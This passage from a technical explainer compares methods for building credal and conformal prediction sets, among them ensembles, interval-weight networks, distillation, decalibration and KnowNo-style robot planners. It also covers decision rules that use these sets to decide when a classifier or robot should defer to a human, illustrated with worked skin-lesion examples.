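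Averaging can also reduce disagreement without adding knowledge. The five benign probabilities in Case 2 have a standard deviation of about 0.39. If each member were itself the average of 25 independently trained networks that varied this much, the standard deviation would be about 0.08. The training photographs would provide no more evidence about the case, but a trigger based on disagreement would refer far fewer cases to a human.

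Resampling the data is the oldest way to make ensemble members differ. Each network trains on a random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, and misses about 37% of the examples. If a rule depends on a handful of photographs, only some members will learn it. But if the training set contains no pale melanomas, no sample will either. Three newer methods create differences by other means.

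### A cut-off for plausible models

Löhr and colleagues first define which models belong in the set. A model's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gives to the true labels of all the training examples. Its relative likelihood is its likelihood divided by that of the best-fitting model. A model is considered plausible if its relative likelihood is at least α, a cut-off between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. This α is unrelated to the fraction α in the intersection probability.

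A coin shows how this works. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, the best-fitting chance of heads is 0.6. A fair coin has a relative likelihood of

(0.5^6 × 0.5^4) / (0.6^6 × 0.4^4) = 0.82

With a cut-off of 0.9, the plausible chances of heads run from about 0.53 to 0.67, which excludes a fair coin. Lowering the cut-off to 0.8 widens the range enough to include it. The range narrows with more evidence. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, a cut-off of 0.9 gives a range of only about 0.593 to 0.607.

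A network with millions of weights has too many plausible settings to list, so Löhr and colleagues approximate the set with an ensemble. They train one network as well as they can, then train each of the others only until it reaches its own target fit, with the targets spaced evenly between α and 1. Stopping early gives the members different degrees of fit, but their predictions could still be alike, so the method also adds a large constant, 100, to one label's score at the start of each network's training. In a lesion classifier, network 1 would start with nearly all its probability on benign, network 2 on monitor, network 3 on malignant and network 4 on benign again. The set initially covers every possible distribution and shrinks during training. In an ordinary ensemble, the untrained members all give nearly even odds, so the set starts at its narrowest and widens with training.

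The cut-off has a clear statistical meaning, but it does not determine when the clinic should ask a human. A low value widens the sets for familiar photographs as well as unfamiliar ones. In the tests, a cut-off of 1 was the best of the values tried for distinguishing familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones. At that setting, no network's training is deliberately stopped early, and most of the variety comes from the networks' different starting points.

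### Members that prepare for different futures

The ensemble of Wang and colleagues, called CreDRO, varies the assumption that future cases will resemble the training data. Its tool is distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on the worst mix of cases within some range of possible mixes. Networks learn from small batches of examples. In this method, member i calculates its loss on the whole batch but learns only from the share δ_i with the highest losses:

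δ_i = δ_G + (i − 1) × (1 − δ_G) / (M − 1)

The designer chooses δ_G, the share of each batch that the most pessimistic member learns from. With five members, a batch of 128 photographs and δ_G at 0.5, the members learn from the hardest 64, 80, 96, 112 and all 128. The idea is that hard examples often belong to groups that are rare in the training data and may be more common after deployment. If the members disagree about a photograph, its predicted label depends on how much the data after deployment differ from the training data.

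Hard examples can also be mislabelled ones, so the team corrupted 10% and then 20% of the training labels and compared the method with a version that gave extra weight to randomly chosen examples. The version that chose examples by loss still detected unfamiliar images better. A more basic limit is that the method can reweight training examples but can't add new ones. An ensemble of this kind may therefore prepare for a clinic where pale melanomas are more common than in the training set, but only if the training set contains some.

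Neither CreDRO nor the relative-likelihood ensemble takes much longer to train than an ordinary ensemble. With five members on CIFAR-10, training took about 6,260 seconds for the ordinary ensemble, 6,570 for CreDRO and 6,680 for the relative-likelihood ensemble. Each needs one forward pass per member for every new case.

### Several priors and several designs

The width of a credal Bayesian network's prediction set reflects the designer's uncertainty about which prior and which network design to use. Caprio and colleagues fit a network for each pairing of prior and design, then take the convex hull of the predictions. The priors might centre the weights on negative values, zero or positive values, each with a small or a large spread. They consider two to five priors and two to five designs usually enough, which means between 4 and 25 fits. If each fit averages its predictions over five random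 draws of its weights, producing a set from nine fits takes 45 forward passes.

This method takes the most computation of any in the section, yet it still loses part of the ignorance it represents. Each fit averages over its own uncertain weights before its prediction enters the set, so the set's width comes only from differences between priors and between designs. Its advantage over an ordinary ensemble is that different designs can break the false agreement that a shared architecture encourages. The approximation can undo some of this, because, as Caprio and colleagues point out, it could in theory map several different posteriors (the updated distributions over the weights) to the same one. They suggest changing the approximation if that happens.

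### Networks with interval weights

A single network can also output a range for each label directly. In *CreINNs* (Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues, 2024), every weight is an interval, stored as a centre and a radius. If a unit receives the value 2 and multiplies it by a weight of 0.5 ± 0.1, the product lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If the next weight is −0.3 ± 0.1, the next product lies between −0.48 (1.2 × −0.4) and −0.16 (0.8 × −0.2). After the last layer, each label has a range of scores.

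Applying softmax separately to the low scores and the high scores can produce a "lower" probability above the "upper" one. The network therefore uses an Interval SoftMax, which holds the other labels at the midpoints of their ranges:

lower(k) = exp(low_k) / [exp(low_k) + sum over the other labels of exp(mid_j)]

upper(k) = exp(high_k) / [exp(high_k) + sum over the other labels of exp(mid_j)]

If the scores from the first section are 3.00 ± 1 for benign, 2.92 ± 1 for monitor and exactly 0.47 for malignant, the probability ranges are 0.27 to 0.73 for benign and 0.24 to 0.70 for monitor, while malignant stays at 0.04. Not all of these values are possible together. If monitor is at least 0.24 and malignant is 0.04, benign can't exceed 0.72. A last step trims each bound to a value that some distribution in the set reaches.

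The arithmetic guarantees that any ordinary network whose weights lie inside the intervals gives scores inside the score ranges, so one interval network stands for infinitely many ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues state that the guarantee also holds for the probabilities, but it can fail there because the Interval SoftMax holds the other labels' scores at their midpoints. In the illustration, scores of 2.00 for benign, 3.92 for monitor and 0.47 for malignant are all within their ranges, but ordinary softmax gives a benign probability of 0.12, below the lower bound of 0.27. The guarantee also doesn't show that the weight intervals have a sensible width. Training minimises the usual classification loss on the intersection probability, which is a single point in the set, and no term in the loss compares the width with how much the network has left to learn. The radii start from random values,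 and training changes them only through their effect on that one point.

Ranges also tend to grow from layer to layer, so deep interval networks need an extra step that rescales the centres and radii. Each weight takes two numbers, so Wang and colleagues compared ensembles of five interval networks with ensembles of ten ordinary ones to keep the parameter counts about equal.

### Networks with two outputs per label

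Another design needs less computation because it leaves the weights unchanged and modifies only the last layer. *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues) gives each label two outputs, the midpoint and half-width of its score range. The Interval SoftMax turns these into lower and upper probabilities. For a network with 1,000 labels, the change raised the number of parameters from 25.6 million to 27.6 million and the time per image from 5.5 to 5.7 milliseconds.

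The training loss has two terms:

loss = average of −log upper(true label) over the whole batch + average of −log lower(true label) over the hardest share δ

The first term assumes that the training data are representative of future data. The second concentrates on the hard examples, like the pessimistic members of CreDRO, and the gap between the two bounds is meant to represent uncertainty about a future shift. The width of the gap depends heavily on δ. With δ at 0.5, the average difference between highest and lowest entropy was 0.36 bits on CIFAR-10 images and 1.61 bits on photographs of house numbers, which the network had not trained on. With δ near 0.97, the differences were 0.02 and 0.16 bits. The gap was larger for the house numbers at both settings, so either setting could support a trigger, but each would need its own threshold.

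Löhr and colleagues object that this loss pushes the lower bound up to the upper one, leaving a single point. Both terms of the loss are smallest when the true label's two bounds equal 1, so the objection is convincing for images the network has learned well. For unfamiliar images, Wang and colleagues show that the sets often keep some width. But on a task with 100 labels, the later paper on CreDRO reports ranges so narrow that the software had difficulty calculating their entropy.

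The method for combining several of these networks is also a concern for anyone building a trigger, because it averages the lower bounds and averages the upper bounds. Suppose one network gives "benign" a probability range of 0.85 to 0.95 and another gives it 0.05 to 0.15. The average is 0.45 to 0.55, which is no wider than either range, even though the two ranges don't overlap. The credal wrapper takes the extremes instead, which would give 0.05 to 0.95. Ensembles of interval-weight networks also average their bounds. An ask trigger would be safer if it kept each network's separate range as well.

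### Mass on groups of labels, and evidence counts

A random-set network, which Manchingal helped to develop, can put probability on groups of labels as well as on single ones. For a lesion it might assign 0.05 to benign, 0.06 to monitor, 0.04 to malignant and 0.85 to the group {benign, monitor}. The lower probability of a label is the amount assigned to that label alone, and the upper probability adds the amounts assigned to larger groups that contain it. Benign therefore ranges from 0.05 to 0.90 and monitor from 0.06 to 0.91, as in Case 2, with one network and one forward pass. Three labels have only 7 possible groups, but ten have 1,023, so a practical network needs a shortlist of groups. Ordinary training data also have only one label per photograph, so how much probability goes to groups depends heavily on how the designer sets up the loss.

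Evidential classifiers output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the network raises e to each score and uses the results as the Dirichlet's parameters. The average distribution is the ordinary softmax output, but the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards, controls the spread. If an engineer cuts off the most extreme 5% of the Dirichlet to get a range for the probability of benign, scores of (3.00, 2.92, 0.47) give about 0.35 to 0.65, and adding 6 to each score narrows the range to about 0.49 to 0.51.

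It is hard to train a network to produce a meaningful level, because no training example comes with a correct Dirichlet to learn from. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Juergens and colleagues, which found that evidential methods often fail to represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully and that their numbers have no clear quantitative meaning. An evidential range takes very little computation, but a clinic would need separate evidence before using it to decide whom to ask.

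### Compressing an ensemble into one network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate a larger model or an ensemble, the teacher. Ordinary distillation copies only the ensemble's average, so it loses the disagreement between members. Wang and colleagues train the student to copy the wrapper's box. For n labels, the student has 2n + 1 outputs: the intersection probability of each label, the width of each label's range, and the fraction α from the intersection formula. For Case 2, the correct outputs would be (0.475, 0.485, 0.04), (0.85, 0.85, 0) and 0.5. For benign, subtracting half of 0.85 from 0.475 recovers the lower bound of 0.05, and adding half recovers the upper bound of 0.90.

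The training loss compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's and adds the squared errors in the widths and in the fraction. The student processed the CIFAR-10 test set in 2.26 seconds, compared with about 11 seconds for the five-network ensemble. It saves time only after deployment, because training it as well as the ensemble roughly doubles the total training time. One pass through the training data took about 660 seconds for the student and about 650 seconds for all five teachers together.

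A distilled width is the student's prediction of how much the teacher networks would disagree. The student learns it from training photographs, on which the teachers have mostly learned to agree, so it has to extrapolate for unfamiliar lesions, where they might disagree widely. In the tests, the student still flagged unfamiliar images well, but enlarging the teacher ensemble from 5 networks to 30 did not clearly improve the student, although it improved the ensemble itself. The method also has trouble with hundreds of labels, because nearly all the probabilities are then close to zero and the squared errors may make training unstable.

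### Shifting the scores of a finished network

Decalibration needs no new training at all. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, begin with one finished network and the relative-likelihood cut-off from the earlier ensemble. They add a number t to the score of one label on every training example at once. As t moves away from zero in either direction, the fit to the training labels gets worse, and a simple search finds the two values at which the relative likelihood falls to the cut-off. For a new case in which the network gives label k the probability p, each of these two values of t yields one bound:

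bound(k) = p × e^t / [1 − p + p × e^t]

If the limits for the benign label are −0.5 and +0.5, a probability of 0.50 becomes a range of 0.38 to 0.62, and a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.92 to 0.97. The search happens once per label, and after that each new case takes a single forward pass and a little arithmetic.

The formula's limits on t are the same for every photograph, so the range for a label depends only on the probability the network gave it. If the network outputs (0.50, 0.46, 0.04) both for a familiar, truly ambiguous lesion and for one unlike anything in its training data, both lesions get the same set, and an ask trigger based on that set can't distinguish them. Decalibration shows how firmly the training data fix the general level of each label's probability. It can't add a sign of unfamiliarity that the original output lacks, and getting such a sign was the main reason for wanting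 a set in Cases 1 and 2.

The method is especially useful for models that few organisations could retrain. Hofman and colleagues applied it to CLIP, which matches images with text, and to TabPFN, a model for tables of data. In their tests on CIFAR-10, ensembles were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images but needed many times as much training.

### Sources of width and computing cost

In the table, M is the number of networks in an ensemble, and passes are counted per new case. Every method that outputs a box or a hull also needs computation beyond these passes to calculate an entropy difference.

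| Method | What makes the set wide | Training | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble with hull or credal wrapper | Random starting weights | M networks | M |
| Ensemble on resampled data | Different samples of the training set, plus random starts | M networks | M |
| Relative-likelihood ensemble | A chosen likelihood cut-off and deliberately different starts | About M networks, some of which stop early | M |
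| CreDRO | Different assumed shifts, plus random starts | M networks, about 5% slower than an ordinary ensemble | M |
| Credal Bayesian network | The designer's choice of priors and network designs | One fit per pairing, usually 4 to 25 | Number of fits × draws per fit |
| Interval-weight network (CreINN) | The radius of each weight | One network with twice the parameters | 1, with at least double the arithmetic |
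| Credal Deep Ensemble | An assumed shift, through the share δ of hard examples | M networks with a larger last layer | M |
| Random-set network | Probability on groups of labels | One network | 1 |
| Evidential classifier | A low overall level of the scores | One network | 1 |
| Distilled ensemble | Imitation of the teachers' disagreement | M teachers, plus a student that costs about as much as five of them | 1 |
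| Decalibration | A chosen likelihood cut-off | None beyond the original network | 1 |

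## Building a set of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction limits how often a set misses the true label, for example to at most one set in ten. A clinic can't get such a limit from the settings that control a credal set's width, such as a likelihood cut-off or a share of hard examples. Conformal prediction works with any network and needs no retraining, only a batch of labelled cases that the network did not train on.

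### A threshold from past cases

In the most common version, split conformal prediction, the clinic first runs the network on n calibration cases and gives each one a score:

score = 1 − the probability the network gave to the true label

A high score means the network gave the true label a low probability. The clinic then chooses a permitted miss rate α, sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as its threshold, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For a new case, it scores each label as if that label were true and keeps those that score no higher than the threshold.

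With 100 calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of 10%, k is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, rounded up to 91. If the 91st smallest score is 0.70, the clinic keeps every label whose probability is at least 0.30.

The clinic can apply this rule to the average of the five networks' probabilities for each of the three lesions. Cases 1 and 2 have the same average, (0.50, 0.46, 0.04), so both return {benign, monitor}. If the system asks a human whenever the set has more than one label, it asks in both cases, although the networks agree in one and conflict in the other. Case 3 returns {benign}, but the lesion is malignant, so the system gives a wrong answer without asking. The guarantee allows this because some sets may miss the correct label.

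The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Random draws from one population meet this condition. The score of the new case's true label is then equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores. The set contains the true label exactly when that score is no higher than the 91st smallest calibration score, which means that it ranks among the lowest 91. The probability is 91/101, or 0.901. Using the 90th score would have given 90/101, or 0.891, which is just too low. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α, and ties can only raise it. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the same proof and credits the result to a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues.

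The guarantee does not depend on the network's accuracy. Even a useless network reaches the 90% hit rate, but its sets are so large that nearly every case goes to a person. A 5% miss rate requires at least 19 calibration cases. With fewer, the formula gives a position past the end of the list of calibration scores, and the only safe set contains every label.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration batches the clinic might have drawn, but the clinic has only one. With 100 cases per batch, the hit rate varies between batches with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A clinic that wants more certainty has to set a higher target or label more cases.

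The permitted miss rate also determines how many cases go to humans. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) tested a system that passes a case to an expert unless the conformal set contains exactly one label. Lowering the permitted miss rate produced larger sets and more deferrals, and accuracy approached that of the best expert. At intermediate miss rates, the combined system was more accurate than either the model or the best expert alone.

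With the score used here, a high miss rate can also increase the workload, because some sets become empty. If the threshold were 0.40, a label would need a probability of at least 0.60, and Cases 1 and 2 would return no labels. Empty sets should therefore trigger a question too. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) interpret an empty set as a sign of a novel input and a two-label set as a sign of an ambiguous one. That interpretation is unreliable with this score, since the near-even split in Case 1 gives two labels at one threshold and none at another.

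### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the use of conformal sets to decide when a robot should ask for help. Its system, KnowNo, is for robots that plan with a large language model. In the paper's main example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot should ask which bowl the person means.

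A language model can express the same action in many ways, and longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities, so the probability of a whole sentence makes a poor score. KnowNo therefore turns planning into a multiple-choice question. The model first writes four different candidate actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model's probabilities of choosing each letter serve as the scores. Split conformal prediction discards the unlikely options. If one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks the right one or stops the robot if the right one is missing. If the answer is E, the person supplies the action.

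If the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out every action, a one-step task fails only when the set misses the right option, so the guarantee about sets becomes a guarantee about tasks. To make the guarantee hold for one fixed calibration batch, Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and set a stricter threshold so that 99% of such batches would reach the target. By their formula, a target of 85% means calibrating for about 89%. Labelling the 400 scenarios took about 1.5 hours for one-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones.

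Tasks with several steps are harder to cover. If each of five steps had a separate 90% guarantee and the misses were independent, the chance that all five sets contain the correct action could be as low as 59%. The steps are also not exchangeable, because each action changes what the robot sees next. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration case and scores it by its worst step. If the model gave the correct actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.35, the task's score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. KnowNo sets the threshold from these task scores, and the robot applies it at every step.

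The method works because the lowest probability in a sequence passes the threshold exactly when all of them do. Sets built one step at a time therefore contain the whole correct plan as often as a set built from the complete sequence would. Calibration assumes that all earlier actions were correct. This is also true for the robot as long as every set so far has contained the correct action, because the robot either takes the only action in the set or the person tells it which one is correct.

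In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls on a table, following instructions with a vague object name, number or position. With a target of 85% and 200 trials per setting, Ren and colleagues found that KnowNo's success rate stayed closer to the target overall than the alternatives' rates did. One alternative, Simple Set, adds options in order of probability until their total reaches a chosen level. KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set at some success levels. Another method ran the model with 20 different prompts and counted how often it chose each option. This did well at some settings but needed 20 times the computation, and in some scenarios all 20 runs missed the correct option. Repeated runs of one model can share a mistake, as the five networks did in Case 3.

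The team also tested real robots. One arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which were available to the model. A mobile robot in an office kitchen handled one-step requests, some of them ambiguous or unsafe. The team tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans, so that the two methods differ mainly in how much help the robot asks for.

| | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
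|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Food sorting, Simple Set | matched | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Food sorting, no help | none | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | matched | 87% | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo's plans met both targets, but only 76% of the kitchen tasks succeeded because the guarantee doesn't cover dropped objects and other failures of execution. In food sorting, the model planned 41% of trials correctly without help, but KnowNo asked for help in 92% of trials. If the trials were comparable, KnowNo asked for help in at least 33% of them even though the model's first choices would all have been right. KnowNo asks more often with a weaker model. With GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content, 87%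 of the kitchen plans were correct, but the help rate rose to 86%.

### Robot teams and smaller sets

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Jun Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extended the method to teams. If each robot has 28 possible actions, a team of 15 has about 5 × 10²¹ joint actions, far too many to score. In the paper's planner, S-ATLAS, the robots choose one after another, and each is given the earlier choices. The worst-step score covers every robot at every step, so one threshold applies to the whole team, and a person can see which robot is unsure.

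In 110 simulated household missions with GPT-3.5, the planner succeeded 94.6% of the time with a 90% target and 96.6% with a 95% target, asking for help on 4.4% and 8.1% of decisions. It asked far less often than KnowNo, but the instructions were clear ("deliver a tomato and an apple to the sink"), so it had little to ask about except its own mistakes. With the much smaller Llama 2-7b, it needed help with 25% of decisions at the 90% target. For teams of two robots, S-ATLAS with Llama 3-8b asked about 8% of decisions, while a version of KnowNo that treated the team as a single robot asked about 30%.

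An uncertain robot in S-ATLAS can also have the team choose again in a different order before it asks a person. This removed the need to ask in two of five trial scenarios. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because the order can also vary in the calibration sequences. The argument seems incomplete, because retrying until a set has one answer selects for small sets, and the guarantee doesn't apply to sets selected that way. They switched retries off in their main tests, which avoided the problem.

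Another way to reduce questions is to train the model to produce smaller sets. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) adds a second term to the usual training loss. This term applies when the set contains both the correct action and a rival, and it grows with the amount by which the strongest rival's probability exceeds the cut-off. If the set misses the correct action, only the usual loss applies, so the model learns to include the correct action before it learns to exclude rivals. The cut-off changes as the model does, so the software recalculates it at intervals during training.

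The team fine-tuned a small model, Gemma3-1B, on 4,000 simulated grid-world missions, such as fetching a ball or putting it next to a key. With a 95% target, the new loss reduced the help rate, the share of steps at which the model asked a question, from 12.7% to 9.7%. It also raised the share of missions completed without questions from 41.2% to 49.8%. The model covered 98.7% of missions both with and without the new loss, so it asked more often than the target required. The relative reduction in the help rate was larger at an 85% target, from 3.7% to 1.0%, and small at 96%, from 14.4% to 13.3%. In 80 missions with a new layout and new objects, the help rate fell from 11.7% to 6%, and coverage stayed above 95%, although this was not guaranteed.

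Most conformal methods aim for a small average set, but the number of questions a human gets depends on how many sets contain more than one label. Two sets with one and five labels have the same average size as two sets with three labels each, but the first pair leads to one question and the second to two. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a score designed to produce more single-label sets while keeping the average size low.

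### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over cases. If 900 of 1,000 lesions are of a common type with 96% coverage and the other 100 are pale ones with 36% coverage, overall coverage is still 90%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns that people often mistakenly apply the stated rate to the particular set in front of them.

One remedy is to calibrate each true label separately. Suppose the network gives many malignant calibration cases a very low probability of malignancy, so the cut-off for "malignant" must fall to 0.02. Case 3 then returns {benign, malignant} and goes to the doctor. Every other photograph that the network gives at least a 2% probability of malignancy, and that has a second label in its set, also goes to the doctor, including Cases 1 and 2. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*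 (2026) used label-by-label calibration to check face photographs against the standards for travel documents. The conformal method provided a guarantee, but an abstention rule simply tuned on the calibration data gave fewer false positives for a comparable number of retaken photographs.

The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that it may not hold when the distribution shifts. If the clinic calibrates on one hospital's patients and then receives another's, the new scores are no longer equally likely to fall at each place in the ranking, so the first step of the proof fails. The sets may still be small, which can make the model look confident even though the guarantee no longer applies.

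For an ask trigger, the most serious gap is that the miss rate doesn't limit the error rate among single-label sets, which are the cases the model handles alone. With two labels, a set that contains both is always right and an empty set is always wrong. All the other misses must be single-label sets, so, as Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show,

error rate among single-label sets = (miss rate − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets

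The table shows three invented rules for telling benign from malignant lesions. Each has a miss rate of exactly 10%.

| Per 1,000 cases | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sets | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Single-label sets, right | 800 | 150 | 900 |
| Single-label sets, wrong | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Sets with both labels | 100 | 750 | 0 |
| Coverage | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Answer rate | 90% | 25% | 92% |
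| Selective risk | 11% | 40% | 2% |

Rule B asks about three-quarters of its cases and is still wrong on 40% of the rest. With more than two labels, a set of several labels can also miss the true one, so the formula gives an upper limit on the error rate for cases where the rule doesn't ask, not the exact rate. The same gap affects KnowNo, whose food-sorting plans failed in 24% of trials. Its guarantee would have allowed all of the 8% of trials run without help to be among those failures.

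*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) recommends measuring the rates of answers, deferrals and wrong single-label sets directly. After fixing its thresholds on the calibration cases, the clinic uses a separate audit batch to count how often each kind of set occurs with each true label. These counts give the three rates, and ordinary binomial statistics give a margin of error for each. The audit needs its own cases because the thresholds were fitted to the calibration batch, so counts from that batch would be biased.

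### A guarantee for credal sets

Conformal prediction can also calibrate a set of distributions. Each calibration case then has a distribution over labels instead of a single true label, and this distribution usually comes from asking several people. If six of ten dermatologists call a lesion benign, three say to monitor it and one calls it malignant, its distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) scores each calibration case by how far the network's distribution is from the human one. The threshold is again a quantile of the scores, and the set for a new case contains every distribution whose distance from the network's output is within that threshold. By the same ranking argument as before, the set contains the new case's true distribution with probability at least 1 − α.

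One of their distances, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. With a threshold of 0.15, the average for Cases 1 and 2 gives a range of 0.35 to 0.65 for benign and 0 to 0.19 for malignant, and Case 3 gives 0.80 to 1 for benign. The permitted distance is the same for every photograph, so the set is about equally wide for familiar and unfamiliar ones, and its width is a poor trigger for asking a human. Javanmardi and colleagues acknowledge this and propose either scaling the distance from case to case or using a network that outputs a Dirichlet distribution, whose spread affects the size of the set.

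They tested the method on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which many people judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Average coverage met or exceeded the target for every score they tried. They also used CIFAR-10H, which adds many people's labels to the CIFAR-10 test images. The network had been trained on single labels, so only calibration and testing needed several labels per image. For one image, the network gave cat a much higher probability than dog, while people were almost evenly split. The credal set showed high epistemic uncertainty for that image, which revealed a mistake that the network's own confidence would have hidden.

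Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, scored each candidate distribution by averaging the labels' separate scores, weighted by that distribution's probabilities. The resulting set of distributions is always closed and convex, as the definition of a credal set requires. They also used it to find the smallest set of labels whose lower probability is at least 1 − δ. This label set contains the true label with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), or about 90% if both α and δ are 5%. On skin cases sorted into low, medium and high risk, and on two other datasets, the sets reached their targets and were mostly smaller than those of an earlier method.

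However, the weighted average causes a problem for a trigger because it is highest for a distribution that puts all its probability on one label. Any non-empty set therefore includes a distribution with no uncertainty. Javanmardi and colleagues tested a score of this kind and found that the lowest entropy in the set tended to be zero. Under the usual entropy measures, all the uncertainty in Case 1 would then count as epistemic, although the five networks agree perfectly.

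The main difficulty is collecting repeated labels. Five readings for each of 100 calibration lesions means 500 readings, and five per lesion still gives a rough estimate. If 60% of all dermatologists would call a lesion benign, the share who say so in a random panel of five has a standard deviation of 0.22, which is more than the permitted distance in the example above. The basic guarantee then covers the noisy distribution from such a panel. Javanmardi and colleagues proved that a stricter miss rate and a wider threshold extend it to the true distribution, provided the clinic can limit how large the noise might be. They leave open how to set that limit in general.

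Even a very large panel shows only how expert opinion is distributed. If most dermatologists who see only the photograph would call the lesion in Case 3 benign, a credal set can cover their opinions perfectly and still give no reason to order a biopsy.

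## Turning the set into a decision to act or ask

After an ensemble produces a credal set for a lesion, the clinic has to decide whether to assign a label or call the doctor. It can check whether every distribution in the set leads to the same label, and call the doctor if they don't all agree. Alternatively, it can reduce the set to a single number, such as the width of a range, and call the doctor if that number is above a threshold.

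### Rules that compare the labels

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the best-known decision rules for sets of probabilities. If every error costs the same, four of them work like this:

- **Interval dominance** discards a label if some other label's lower probability is above its upper probability.
- **Maximality** discards a label if one particular rival is more probable under every distribution in the set. The naive credal classifier uses this rule.
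- **E-admissibility** keeps only the labels that are the most probable under at least one distribution in the set.
- **Maximin expected utility**, also called Γ-maximin, judges each action by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution and picks the action that does best. If the system has to name a label, this is the one with the highest lower probability, which is how Caprio and colleagues get a single answer from a credal set.

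Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility each return a list of labels. The system acts if the list has one label and asks otherwise. In Case 1, the lower probability of benign (0.50) is above the upper probability of monitor (0.46), so interval dominance leaves only benign and the system acts on it. In Case 2, the highest lower probability is 0.06, for monitor. The probability of malignant is at most 0.04, so interval dominance discards it. Benign can reach 0.90 and monitor 0.91, so both stay and the system asks. In Case 3, interval dominance leaves only benign, so the system acts on the wrong label.

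Maximality and E-admissibility give the same results for all three lesions. Two more invented lesions show where the rules differ, using only two networks each to keep the arithmetic short. In Case 4, the networks' outputs are (0.52, 0.44, 0.04) and (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). In Case 5, they are (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.25, 0.70).

| | Cases 1 and 3 | Case 2 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
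| Interval dominance | benign | benign, monitor | benign, monitor | all three |
| Maximality | benign | benign, monitor | benign | all three |
| E-admissibility | benign | benign, monitor | benign | benign, malignant |
| Maximin, if it can't ask | benign | monitor | benign | monitor |

In Case 4, both networks rank benign first, but its probability range (0.40 to 0.52) overlaps the range for monitor (0.35 to 0.44). The system therefore asks a human under interval dominance but acts under maximality, which compares the labels within each distribution. In Case 5, every distribution in the set gives monitor a probability of 0.25 and at least one of the other two labels a probability of 0.375 or more. E-admissibility drops monitor because it is never the most probable label. Maximality keeps it because neither benign nor malignant is more probable than monitor under both networks.

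Maximality keeps every label that E-admissibility keeps, and interval dominance keeps every label that maximality keeps. Interval dominance is therefore the most cautious of the three, as *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) points out. Apart from ties, maximality and E-admissibility trigger a question in the same cases. If only one label is ever the most probable, E-admissibility returns it alone, and so does maximality, because that label beats every rival under every distribution. The two rules differ only in the list of labels the doctor sees. With two labels, all three rules agree.

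In Case 5, maximin picks monitor because it is guaranteed a 0.25 chance of being right, while benign and malignant could each have a chance as low as 0.05. It does so even though monitor isn't the most probable option under any distribution in the set. This may be a sensible hedge when nobody is available to ask, but a clinic with a doctor on duty has little reason to use it.

Interval dominance is practical because it needs only the lower and upper probabilities, so it gives the same answer for the hull and the box. Maximality and E-admissibility need the whole set. The box for Case 4 includes (0.40, 0.44, 0.16), which puts monitor ahead, so with the box, maximality would also trigger a question to a human. An engineer who stores only the ranges can't tell that the networks agreed on the order.

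None of the three list-making rules accounts for how likely the top label is to be wrong. If all the networks give the same probabilities, the system acts on the most probable label, however small its lead. It would act if every network gave (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), and it acts in Case 1 despite an even chance of error. No rule computed from an ensemble can detect a mistake that all the networks share, like the one in Case 3, as Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge.

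### Adding the cost of a wrong answer

Maximin can handle the even split in Case 1 once asking is one of the available actions. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses κ and asking earns 0. If a label has probability q, giving it as the answer earns on average

q × 1 − (1 − q) × κ = q × (1 + κ) − κ

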